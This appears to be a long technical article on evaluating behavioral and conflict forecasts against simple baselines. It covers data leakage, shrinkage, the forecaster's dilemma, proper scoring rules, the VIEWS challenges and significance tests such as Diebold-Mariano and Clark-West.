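*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 students who rated five feelings once a day for up to a year. A model with 21 measures of phone use, movement and sleep, plus a number identifying the student, explained 18% to 49% of the variance, depending on the feeling. A model with only the identifying number explained 17% to 50%.

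Rodríguez Rodríguez returned to the StudentLife data. Guessing each student's own average happiness missed by 0.53 points, and guessing the overall average missed by 0.71. A regression on sleep, stress, phone use and social contact did about as well as the overall average. But the personal averages again included the days they were predicting, and there were only 220 reports from 38 students. A student with one report automatically has an error of zero. For a student with five reports, predicting each report from the other four would raise the error by a quarter. The true advantage of the personal average is therefore smaller.

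A person's last answer sometimes predicts their next one better than their average does. Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, compared a random forest, a common machine-learning method, with simple rules on questionnaires from seven health-app datasets. The person's last answer was the best simple rule in four datasets, and an average of their past answers was best in the other three. Both rules often did about as well as the random forest, though the forest was untuned.

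### Known people and newcomers

The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on whom the system will forecast. For people whose records it already has, it should train on their earlier days and test on their later ones. For newcomers, it should train on some people and test on others, with no day from a test person in the training data.

Splitting each person's days at random does not test either task. If the training data include Monday and Wednesday, a flexible model can guess Tuesday from the days on either side. For the walker, someone who knew the states on the day before and the day after could reach a Brier score of 0.045, a skill of 36% against the Markov forecast. A real forecast cannot use this information because the day after has not happened yet.

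Splitting many people's days at random between training and test data also lets a model recognize people. In the study by Phanord and colleagues, phone data seemed to explain 14% to 38% of the variance in students' feelings, even without the identifying number, when the training data included other days from the same students. When the researchers held out whole students, the explained variance fell to between −11% and 1%, so the model was at best about as accurate as guessing the mean. The model had probably used the phone measures to identify the students.

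Allgaier and Pryss measured how much optimism this causes. They first estimated performance within the training data, then tested on people who had joined later. When the estimate ignored who had filled in each questionnaire, it was about five points higher than the score on newcomers, on average over the seven datasets. When it kept each person's questionnaires together when splitting the data, it was about three points higher. Splitting by person reduced the optimism but didn't remove it, perhaps because people who join later differ from those who join early.

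The gap can be much larger for diagnosis. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (2026) reviewed 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from brain recordings. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% where information from the test data had leaked into training, and 86% where it had not. Leakage also comes from using the test data to choose inputs, so splitting by person would close only part of that gap.

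Many papers don't give enough detail for readers to check whether test data leaked into training. According to *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (2026), about 35% of longitudinal studies of depression or anxiety did not clearly state whether they had processed the training and test data separately. Many researchers standardize the inputs using each person's average, which can also leak test data if it includes test days.

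### One score for each person

Once the split is right, the next step is to compute each person's error and the error of their own baseline on the same test days. This is necessary even with a separate model for each person. Phanord and colleagues trained a separate model for each student, and their best-looking result came from pooling the predictions, which explained 22% to 54% of the variance. But models with no inputs, which could only learn each student's average, explained 16% to 50% by the same calculation. When they scored one test set at a time, the explained variance was −16% to −6% with the phone data and −8% to −4% without it.

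We can average each person's skill or calculate one skill from everyone's combined scores, and the two results can disagree. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.08 for the walker, compared with 0.16 for always forecasting the base rate. For someone who walks on 99% of days, the model scores 0.0198 and the base rate forecast scores 0.0099. The model's skill is 50% for the walker and −100% for the other person, an average of −25%. If we divide the sum of the model's scores by the sum of the base rate forecasts' scores and subtract the result from 1, the skill is 41%.

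Adding up errors across people gives more weight to those whose behavior varies, while averaging each person's skill can let one very steady person dominate the result. Hamill and Juras prefer averages when every place should count equally. Because some people hardly ever change, it is safer to report the combined skill, the median person's skill, and the share of people for whom the model beat the baseline. A histogram of the differences in error between the model and the baseline shows how they vary from person to person.

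The distribution of scores across people can matter more than the average. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study that predicts which social media sessions people will regret, calculated a separate AUC for each participant and counted someone as suitable for the system if their AUC was at least 0.70. Of the 19 people with both phone and smartwatch data, five qualified with phone data alone and five with data from both devices, but they were not the same five. The study averaged results over 50 random splits of each person's sessions, which makes the estimates more stable but does not test forecasts of later sessions.

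Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) split their data by time in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. They followed patients with recurrent depression for up to a year, trained models for each of 11 patients on at least 60 days of data, and tested them on up to 30 days that followed. The reference was each patient's average in the training period. Linear models beat it for eight patients, by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, and did worse for two of the other three. Random forests beat it for a different set of eight.

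The patient with the gain of 1.23 had a very poor baseline, probably because their symptoms had moved away from their earlier average. A "same as yesterday" forecast would have adapted to that shift, and so could a model given the elapsed time as an input, as these models were. The gain may therefore reflect a slow drift rather than anything in the phone data. Schreynemackers and colleagues note that comparisons with simple personal baselines are still rare in this field.

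### Personal baselines from short records

A personal baseline is unreliable when it is based on a short record. Suppose people's rates of walking average 0.6 with a variance of 0.04, so they typically differ from the average by about 0.2. The day-to-day variance within one person then averages 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.2. If a newcomer walks on each of the first three days, their observed frequency is 100%, which would be a poor forecast.

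A better estimate pulls the observed frequency toward the group's rate, which statisticians call shrinkage:

$$\hat p = \frac{n\,\bar x + k\,m}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{variance within people}}{\text{variance between people}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of days on record, $\bar x$ is the person's frequency on those days, and $m$ is the group's rate. In the example, $k$ is 0.2/0.04 = 5, so the group's rate counts as much as five days of evidence. The newcomer's estimate is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.6)/8 = 0.75. With no record, the estimate is the group's rate.

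If days are independent, the expected Brier scores for forecasts of the next day are as follows:

| Days on record | Group's rate | Person's own frequency | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| 30 | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.206 |

When a person has three days on record, their own frequency is a worse forecast than the group's rate, so a study that used their frequency as the reference would overstate the model's skill. After 30 days, shrinking the person's frequency toward the group's rate makes little difference.

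The variance between people has to be estimated from the training data. The variance of the observed frequencies is too high an estimate because it includes chance variation. With ten days of data per person, the observed frequencies in the example would have a variance of 0.06, of which 0.2/10 = 0.02 is due to chance.

Steady behavior makes a record less informative than its length suggests. The walker's record has an autocorrelation of 0.75, so 28 consecutive days give an estimate of the rate about as precise as four or five independent days would. The Markov forecast needs two frequencies, one for days after a walk and one for days after no walk. The second would be estimated from about five days, so both should be shrunk toward the group's frequencies.

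Hammelrath and colleagues describe hybrid models, which learn a common pattern from everyone and adjust it to each person. Unlike a purely personal model, a hybrid model can make forecasts for people with no record.

### When telling people apart is the goal

Some users need between-person skill. A clinic that can phone only half of its patients wants to know who will miss their pills, and a doctor who screens for depression wants to know who has it. A model that predicts a stranger's survey answers also needs this skill, and has little of it if its predictions stay close to the population average. For this reason, the review by DeMasi and colleagues excludes studies that aim to distinguish between people.

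For such uses the group's rate is a fair reference if the test is on newcomers. If a questionnaire could sort the 100 people correctly before their first day, its skill of 81% would be real. But the advantage would not last long, because sorting them by a single day's record is 95% accurate, and sorting them by the majority of three days is 99% accurate.

The reference forecast should also include whatever the user already knows about each person. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) used smartphone data to predict changes in symptoms over two weeks, with an AUC of 0.74 for depression. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the symptom score from the start of the period, which a clinic would already have. That score helps predict changes as well as levels, because people with unusually high scores tend to improve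 and people with very low scores have little room to improve.

When the aim is to tell people apart, the number of people matters more than the number of days. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used phones or wearable devices to detect diagnosed disorders. The median study had about 60 participants, and only one study tested its model on outside data. If a model diagnoses 80% of 60 people correctly, the standard error is about five percentage points, however many days of data each person supplied.

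## Scoring the days when behavior changes

The walker changes on only 80 of 1,000 days, and those are the days a coach or doctor most wants to know about in advance. A forecast that someone who walked yesterday will walk again is usually right but rarely useful, and so is a forecast that a user won't interrupt an AI agent at a step where users hardly ever do. But scoring forecasters on only the walker's 80 days of change would give the best score to one who always predicts a change, which takes no knowledge of the person.

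Suppose someone forecasts the opposite of yesterday every day, with certainty. On change days this is always right, so its Brier score is 0. Here are the scores of the other forecasts on the same days:

| Forecast | 80 change days | Other 920 days | All 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of yesterday | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.34 | 0.144 | 0.16 |
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.013 | 0.0635 |
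| Model B | 0.75 | 0.026 | 0.0845 |
| Markov | 0.77 | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| Persistence | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

Model A, which uses yesterday's entry and the warning sign, scores about four times better than the coin flip over all days but more than twice as badly on change days. The opposite-of-yesterday forecast moves from worst over all days to best on change days. Model B also scores better than the Markov forecast on change days, because its overconfident forecast of 0.1 on warned days scores well whenever the person does stop.

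### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. When people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian seismologists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the seismologists three years later.

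Their simulation shows how much the selection can distort a ranking. They drew 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster could see and a larger part that nobody could. The "perfect" forecaster predicted the visible part, and the "extremist" predicted the same value plus 2.5. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

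Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster kept its lead on extreme cases when most of the variation in the outcome was predictable. But changes in a steady person's behavior are usually hard to predict, so the dilemma applies in full.

If forecasts are scored only on days when behavior changes, even a sensible forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of change. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecast was any good. A forecaster who expects that question only after a shortage can exaggerate the chance of one without being penalized on ordinary days, because nobody checks the forecast then.

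### Why the score stops being proper

Let $q$ be the forecaster's belief about the chance of a change today, and $c$ the chance they state. If every day counts, their expected Brier score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$$

which is smallest at $c = q$, so honesty is the best policy. If only change days count, the second term disappears and $q(1-c)^2$ remains. That is smallest at $c = 1$ whatever the forecaster believes, as long as a change is possible at all.

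Giving change days extra weight, instead of dropping the others, causes a milder version of the same problem. If a change day counts $w$ times as much as any other day, the best forecast is

$$c = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 11.5$, the 80 change days together count as much as the other 920, so a forecaster who believes that the chance of a change is 8% gets the best expected score by saying 50%. A model trained on equal numbers of change days and other days learns the same inflated probabilities, and its developer has to correct them before anyone uses them.

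Lerch and colleagues note that Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The forecast with the best expected score is then the true distribution multiplied by that weight.

### Choosing days by what was known beforehand

A weight that depends only on what was known before the outcome does no harm. It multiplies both terms of the expected score equally, so the minimum stays at $c = q$. We can therefore score any group of days that someone could have picked out in advance, such as days after a walk or days with a warning sign:

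| Kind of day | Days | Changes | Markov | Model A | Model A's skill against Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a walk, warning | 50 | 20 | 0.3625 | 0.24 | 34% |
| After a walk, no warning | 750 | 20 | 0.0265 | 0.0260 | 2% |
| After no walk | 200 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |

This result is much more informative than the overall skill of 9%, because it shows that Model A cannot predict when the person will start walking again, and those restarts make up half of all changes. On the warned days, the opposite-of-yesterday forecast scores 0.6, the worst so far. The coin flip scores 0.25, almost as good as Model A, which is expected because the person walks on 60% of those days, close to half.

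Lerch and colleagues also approve of grouping days by the forecast itself, as a calibration check does. But in a contest, each forecaster's own forecasts should not decide which days count, since a forecaster could then avoid the difficult ones. The warning sign also has to be defined before anyone looks at the outcomes. Someone who looks through the 80 change days for a late night, a headache or a rainy morning, and then scores the days that had one, is still using the outcomes to choose the days.

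### Weighted scores that stay proper

We can emphasize rare outcomes while still scoring every day. For numerical quantities, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) sums Brier scores over thresholds, and a weighted version puts more weight on some thresholds than on others. If we care about days with very few steps, we can put all the weight on thresholds below 2,000 steps. A forecaster who keeps predicting such days is then penalized on every normal day.

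In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, putting all the weight on thresholds in the top 5% moved the perfect forecaster back ahead of the extremist, with scores of 0.018 and 0.575. A strict cutoff can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only below it, so they suggest a weight that rises smoothly. They also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was better.

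A yes-or-no behavior has only one threshold, so we can't weight some thresholds more than others. The censored likelihood score, another proper score that Lerch and colleagues discuss, becomes the ordinary log score when we apply it to whether the behavior changes.

We can score forecasts of yes-or-no behavior by giving each kind of mistake a penalty. If a missed change counts 9 points and a false alarm counts 1, the same ratio as before, raising an alarm lowers the expected penalty whenever the chance of a change is above 10%. Over 1,000 days, never raising an alarm adds up to 720 points, and raising one every day adds up to 920. The Markov forecast leads to an alarm on each of the 200 days after no walk, for a total of 520 points. Model A adds alarms on the 50 warned days, which reduces the total to 370, or 29% less. The forecaster has no reason to exaggerate, because the 10% rule already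 takes the penalties into account.

### Forecasting "will it change?" every day

The simplest remedy is to keep all the days and ask whether today will differ from yesterday, rather than whether the person will walk today. Model A's forecast of 0.6 on a warned day becomes a 40% chance of a change, and its forecast of 0.2 after a day without a walk becomes a 20% chance.

Model A's Brier score is still 0.0635 when the question is whether behavior will change from yesterday instead of whether the person will walk. Yesterday's state is known, so the new question only swaps the labels on some days, and the squared error stays the same. The natural reference is now the base rate of change. Behavior changes on 8% of days, so a constant forecast of 8% scores 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Model A's skill against that forecast is 14%, compared with 60% against the base rate of walking.

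| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against a constant 8% | AUC for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.08 | −9% | 0.50 |
| Markov | 0.07 | 5% | 0.66 |
| Model A | 0.0635 | 14% | 0.79 |
| Model B | 0.0845 | −15% | 0.61 |

Persistence now always forecasts "no change", so its AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.50. AUC also separates the two models, which both scored 0.92 on the old question. Model B forecasts 1.0 after a walk and 0 after no walk, which both mean "no change", so its forecasts don't distinguish the days when the person might start again from the days when they will almost certainly continue.

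The Markov forecast is still a stronger reference than a constant 8%, so a paper that reports the 14% should also report the 9% against the Markov forecast.

### Precision and recall

Many studies of rare events report precision, the share of alarms followed by a change, and recall, the share of changes preceded by an alarm. Both depend on how high the predicted chance of a change must be to trigger an alarm. Model A never gives a change more than a 40% chance, so at the usual cutoff of 50% it raises no alarms and its recall is zero.

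| Alarm when Model A's chance of a change is | Alarms | Changes caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 25% |
| Above 10% | 250 | 60 | 24% | 75% |
| Any value | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 100% |

Recall looks only at change days, so it has the same flaw as scoring those days alone, and a forecaster who raises an alarm every day scores 100%. Precision groups days by the forecast, which is legitimate, but a forecaster can increase it by raising alarms only when most confident. The two are useful together, at a cutoff fixed in advance and compared with the precision of random alarms, which would be 8% here. A precision of 40% is therefore five times what random alarms would achieve.

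### Credit for near misses

If a forecaster is certain that a person will stop on Tuesday, but the person stops on Wednesday, the forecaster has a squared error of 1 on each of those days, for a total of 2. Someone who forecast no change all week has a total error of only 1. That seems unfair if the forecast was meant to prompt a coach to call the person that week.

Some of the unfairness disappears when forecasters give probabilities. If this forecaster had given each of the two days a 50% chance instead of being certain about one, the total error would have been 0.5, half that of the forecast of no change.

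If the exact day doesn't matter, we can ask every day whether a change will occur within the next three days. For the walker the answer is yes 21% of the time, so we have to recompute the reference too. If it matters how far off the predicted date is, forecasters can give a probability for each possible date of the next change, and we can score these with the CRPS, which is still a proper score. When the change comes on Wednesday, putting 100% on Tuesday gives an error of one day, putting 100% on Saturday gives three days, and splitting evenly between Tuesday and Wednesday gives 0.25.

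It is riskier to match alarms to changes afterward and count any alarm within two days of a change as a hit. An alarm set by the calendar for every fifth day would then catch all of the walker's changes. About 32% of these alarms would count as hits, a higher precision than that of Model A's alarms above 10% in the table. Anyone who uses such a tolerance should also apply it to blind alarms like these.

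### Forecasting escalation in armed conflict

Researchers who forecast wars have faced most of these problems, because most places are peaceful most of the time and policymakers want to know about the exceptions. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a public forecasting project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. In 2020 it held a competition to forecast changes in monthly deaths from conflicts involving a state, for African countries and smaller map squares, two to seven months ahead.

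The target was the change in the natural logarithm of (deaths + 1), so a rise from 9 deaths to 19 counts as 0.69. The organizers scored every month, whether or not anything changed, which avoided the forecaster's dilemma. But 72% of the country-level changes were zero, which made "no change" a strong forecast.

The organizers announced beforehand that the main score would be the mean squared error. They added a score called TADDA, which takes the absolute error and adds a penalty if the forecast is in the wrong direction. If a forecaster predicts a rise of 0.5 and deaths fall by 0.5, the error is 1 and the penalty is 0.452. The penalty applies only when the forecast and outcome lie on opposite sides of a narrow band around zero, so a forecast of no change never incurs it. No entry beat "no change" on TADDA, and the scoring committee decided to rely mainly on the squared error.

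*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected TADDA is often much closer to zero than what the forecaster believes. In one example, a forecaster who expects an average rise of 0.167 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.060, and would do better by reporting zero than by reporting 0.167. Scoring only the days when behavior changes rewards forecasters for always predicting change, while TADDA can reward them for predicting less change than they expect.

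They also built a very simple model, which treats each of the last nine months' death counts as equally likely to recur. These are the average country-level scores for 2017 to 2019:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| VIEWS's combination of models | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Last nine months, tuned for squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Last nine months, tuned for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

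The VIEWS combined forecast had a squared error 30% lower than that of a "no change" forecast, but only 3% lower than that of the average of nine recent months. It did slightly worse than that average two months ahead and 10% better seven months ahead. So averaging a short record would have given most of its apparent skill. Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the size of the change with the squared or absolute error, and separately scoring the stated probability of a rise each month with the Brier score.

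For the next round, VIEWS replaced change with the number of deaths as the target. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 teams forecast a probability distribution of deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and VIEWS stored them until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries. The main score was the CRPS, calculated over every country and month.

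A secondary score gave credit for near misses in the number of deaths. It grouped the counts into ranges, such as 101 to 250, and depended only on the probability given to the range containing the actual number. If a forecaster gave 120 deaths a 50% chance and the actual number was 101, that 50% still counted. Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that this score is not proper for the exact counts.

They also tested simple reference forecasts on earlier years, with data that stopped in October of the year before:

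| Reference | 2018–2022 average CRPS | 2023 CRPS | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed month | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Zero deaths everywhere | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Past 12 months, each equally likely | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

Persistence scored better than a forecast of zero deaths over the first five years but nearly 13 times worse in 2023, because it carries one month's deaths forward through a whole year. If a competition had used persistence as its only reference, almost any entry would have looked skillful. The forecast based on the past 12 months was the best reference overall.

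That reference, which the organizers call Conflictology, was also hard to beat when teams forecast events that had not yet happened. As of February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and map squares, with a Markov model close behind at country level. The organizers added it after the competition began, on the advice of the scoring committee, though one team had already entered a model based on the same idea.

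More complex systems may also get much of their accuracy from recent history. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival method, which looks for recurring patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such squares. This is a single example, and a close count doesn't mean the method picked the right squares.

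The newest round is Fast Forward, a Canadian challenge in which 10 teams forecast conflict deaths using training data that VIEWS compiled. The top prize is $150,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Fast forward*. PRIO's project report *VIEWS-PIN* (February 2026) described the challenge as still running and due to finish that year.

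## Testing whether the gain could be chance

Model A scores 0.0065 better per day than the Markov forecast over 1,000 days, but most of those days provide almost no evidence about which forecast is better. The gain is zero on the 200 days after no walk and only 0.0018 per day on the 730 days when the person walks without a warning. Nearly all of the total gain comes from the 50 warned days. Model A gains 0.54 on each of the 20 warned days when the person stops and loses 0.16 on each of the 30 when they walk anyway. If the person had stopped on 10 of the warned days instead of 20, Model A would have had no gain.

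The standard deviation of the daily gain is 0.081, more than 12 times its mean. We can calculate how many days a test needs from these two numbers. Suppose we want a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gain of this size four times in five. If daily gains are independent, the number of days is

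$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.081}{0.0065}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

That is more than three years of one person's life. With 1,000 days, the power is about 72%.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a contest for AI agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, gives figures for detecting a gain over the market price. The figures assume events with a 50% chance, forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points and a one-sided test. Detecting a gain of 0.02 then takes 348 forecasts, 0.01 takes 1,392, and 0.005 takes 5,567.

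### Comparing the forecasts day by day

The usual test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, uses the daily gains. For each day, subtract the model's squared error from the reference's. Then divide the average gain by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{(\gamma_0 + 2\gamma_1 + 2\gamma_2 + \dots + 2\gamma_K)/n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average gain, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily gains, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between gains $k$ days apart, and $K$ is the largest gap included. A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic for Model A against the Markov forecast is about 2.5.

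Taking the difference within each day removes the variation that the two forecasts share, since both do badly on the same hard days. The standard error of the gain is therefore 0.0026, less than half that of either score. Separate 95% intervals for the two forecasts would overlap heavily, running from 0.057 to 0.083 for the Markov forecast and from 0.052 to 0.075 for Model A.

The covariance terms correct for autocorrelation in the gains. The errors of an ideal forecast made $h$ days ahead are correlated over at most $h - 1$ days, so Diebold and Mariano included only $h - 1$ terms, which means none for forecasts one day ahead. Leaving out the terms works when comparing Model A with the Markov forecast, but not with the base rate. Days without a walk come in runs, and on those days Model A usually beats a constant 0.8 by a wide margin, so its gains come in runs too. If warnings come at random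 on days after a walk, the gains over the base rate have an autocorrelation of 0.37, and the full correction reduces the test statistic from 11.7 to 5.9.

| Reference | Average gain | Days needed if gains are independent | Days needed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.0965 | 60 | 230 |
| Persistence | 0.0165 | 410 | 440 |
| Markov | 0.0065 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

Coroneo and Iacone (2024) warn in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that a significant win can be harder to show against a poor reference forecast than against a good one, because the poor one's errors last longer. Simple references often cause this problem. When they compared a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the difference was not significant, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. When autocorrelation is very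 strong relative to the length of the record, the test instead gives significant results where no difference exists.

Short tests need another correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to Canadian economic forecasts. It multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal curve. With 30 days of forecasts, this shrinks the statistic by 2% for forecasts one day ahead and by 22% for forecasts a week ahead.

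Correcting the test can't make up for missing evidence. About a fifth of the walker's 30-day records contain no warned day. In about one month in 20, there are no warnings and the person walks every day, so Model A gains exactly 0.0018 each day. Because the gains have no variance, the test statistic is infinite, even though the month provides no evidence about whether the warning sign works.

### When the model contains the reference

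Without the warning sign, Model A would be the Markov forecast, so economists say that the reference is nested in the model. This makes the ordinary test too strict. Even if an extra input is useless, a model has to estimate its effect from limited data, and errors in the estimate tend to make the forecast worse. A regression with 20 useless inputs, trained on 1,000 of the walker's days, would have a Brier score about 0.0014 worse than the Markov forecast's. A tie with the reference is therefore some evidence that the inputs are useful.

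Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measured the problem in 48 sets of simulations. A test that should have raised a false alarm 10% of the time typically did so less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many real gains. Their remedy is to add the squared difference between the two forecasts to each day's gain:

$$a_t = (x_t - m_t)^2 - (x_t - f_t)^2 + (m_t - f_t)^2$$

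Here $x_t$ is the outcome, $m_t$ the reference forecast and $f_t$ the model's forecast. The test is whether the average of $a_t$ is above zero, with a one-sided cutoff of 1.282 for a 10% test or 1.645 for a 5% test. In the simulations, the adjusted 10% test typically gave a false positive about 8% of the time.

For Model A, the adjustment raises the average from 0.0065 to 0.0131 and the statistic from 2.5 to 4.4. About 400 days, instead of 1,200, would be enough to detect the sign with the same error rates.

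But a model can pass the adjusted test even when its forecasts are worse than the benchmark's. The overconfident Model B gets a statistic of 4.2 on the same 1,000 days, though its Brier score is 21% worse than the Markov forecast's. The Clark-West test, like the encompassing tests described earlier, shows whether a model has useful information that the benchmark lacks. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's forecasts as they stand should use the Diebold-Mariano test.

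### Resampling blocks of days

A test statistic doesn't show how large the skill might be. For that we need a confidence interval, and the block bootstrap is a practical way to get one when days depend on each other. Pohle and colleagues describe the steps:

1. List the model's score and the reference's score for each day, keeping each pair together.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, allowing repeats, and join them until the new record is as long as the original.
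3. Calculate the skill score on the new record.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

Drawing blocks of consecutive days instead of single days preserves the dependence between nearby days. To choose the block length, Pohle and colleagues suggest taking the fourth root of the number of days, rounding it down, and multiplying by about three, then checking other lengths. For 1,000 days, this gives blocks of 15 days. Model A's skill of 9% against the Markov forecast has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%.

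In one study, an economic model whose parameters could change over time had 1.8% more skill than a version with fixed parameters, over 116 quarters. The 90% interval ran from −14% to 18%, so the data were consistent with a large improvement or a large loss. In a related comparison, allowing for dependence between quarters roughly doubled the width of the interval. Simulations in the same study showed that even these wider intervals tend to be too narrow when dependence is strong.

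When most gains are zero, the choice of method can change the conclusion. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) compares systems for issuing rain warnings in New South Wales over 731 days, and two of the systems had different scores on only 32 of them. In another comparison, between the official forecasts and a recalibrated version of them, the 95% interval for the difference in scores just excluded zero with a block bootstrap and just included it with the Diebold-Mariano method. An analyst who chose the method after seeing these results could have reported either conclusion.

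### Many people, fewer independent days

Studies usually reach 1,200 days by observing many people. Forty people observed for 30 days give 1,200 person-days, but a model that helps someone on Monday will probably help the same person on Thursday too. If any two of a person's daily gains have a correlation of 0.05, the equivalent number of independent days is

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.05} = \frac{1{,}200}{2.45} \approx 490$$

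The power to detect Model A's gain falls from about 80% to 43%. Ignoring the correlation would make the reported standard error 36% too small.

With a correlation of 0.05 between days from the same person, 40 people can't provide more evidence than 40/0.05 = 800 independent days, however long they are observed. The study therefore needs at least 60 people. Observing 120 people for ten days each would provide the equivalent of about 830 independent days from the same 1,200 person-days.

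The simplest correct test averages the gains for each person and treats the 40 averages as the data. A bootstrap that resamples whole people also works. Tests of language models have the same problem when they include several versions of each question, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. It cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

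This adjustment matters when the claim is about people in general. If the claim is only about these 40 people, differences between them are not a source of sampling error. People's behavior may also be correlated, for example if a holiday or a storm keeps everyone at home. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) found strong dependence of this kind between countries when comparing growth forecasts by the OECD and the IMF, and offers tests that allow for it. With enough weeks of data, you can also resample whole weeks for everyone at once.

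### False gains that pass the test

A significance test only checks whether a gain could be due to chance. It can't detect a flaw in the comparison, and it may make a false gain look very certain. If a random split gives a model access to the days on either side of the one it forecasts, the model would need only about 270 of the walker's days to show a significant gain, assuming the gains were independent. Model A's real gain would need 1,200.

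Future information can leak into a forecast even when the test days come after the training days. For example, a developer might smooth step counts with a seven-day average centered on the day being forecast, or fill in missing values by interpolating between their neighbors. Developers can prevent this by calculating every input from data that existed when the forecast was due, and by leaving a gap between the training and test periods at least as long as the forecast horizon. If the forecast is meant for new people, the training and test sets should also contain different people.

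A poorly fitted reference also creates a false gain. Suppose a developer trains a model on years of data but estimates the Markov forecast's two frequencies from the person's last 30 days. Estimation error raises the reference's Brier score by about 0.007, so a model that had learned only the correct frequencies would appear to gain as much as Model A. The reference should get the same training data and updates as the model, and be tuned as carefully.

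Choosing the best of many models can make luck look like skill. If 20 models with no real gain are tested independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significantly better than the reference. The usual remedy is to choose a model on one set of days and score it once on another. Otherwise the analyst must correct for every comparison, including unreported ones, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does.

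*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 entries in ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems and people on real-world questions. It found two entries that were significantly better than the prediction-market price and 437 that were significantly worse. If none of the 90 entries that weren't significantly worse had any real advantage, about two would still have appeared significantly better by chance. After correction for all 527 tests, none was significantly better than the market price. Dominus notes that other people had singled out the two leading entries beforehand, which makes their uncorrected results more credible than if the search itself had found them.

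The test period may also differ from the training period. Suppose the walker becomes more changeable, with an 85% chance of a walk after a walk and 60% after none. The base rate is still 80%, so a constant forecast of 0.8 still scores 0.16, but a Markov forecast with the old frequencies now scores 0.19. The constant forecast would appear to have a skill of 16% against that Markov forecast, but its skill is −7% against one with the new frequencies, which scores 0.15.

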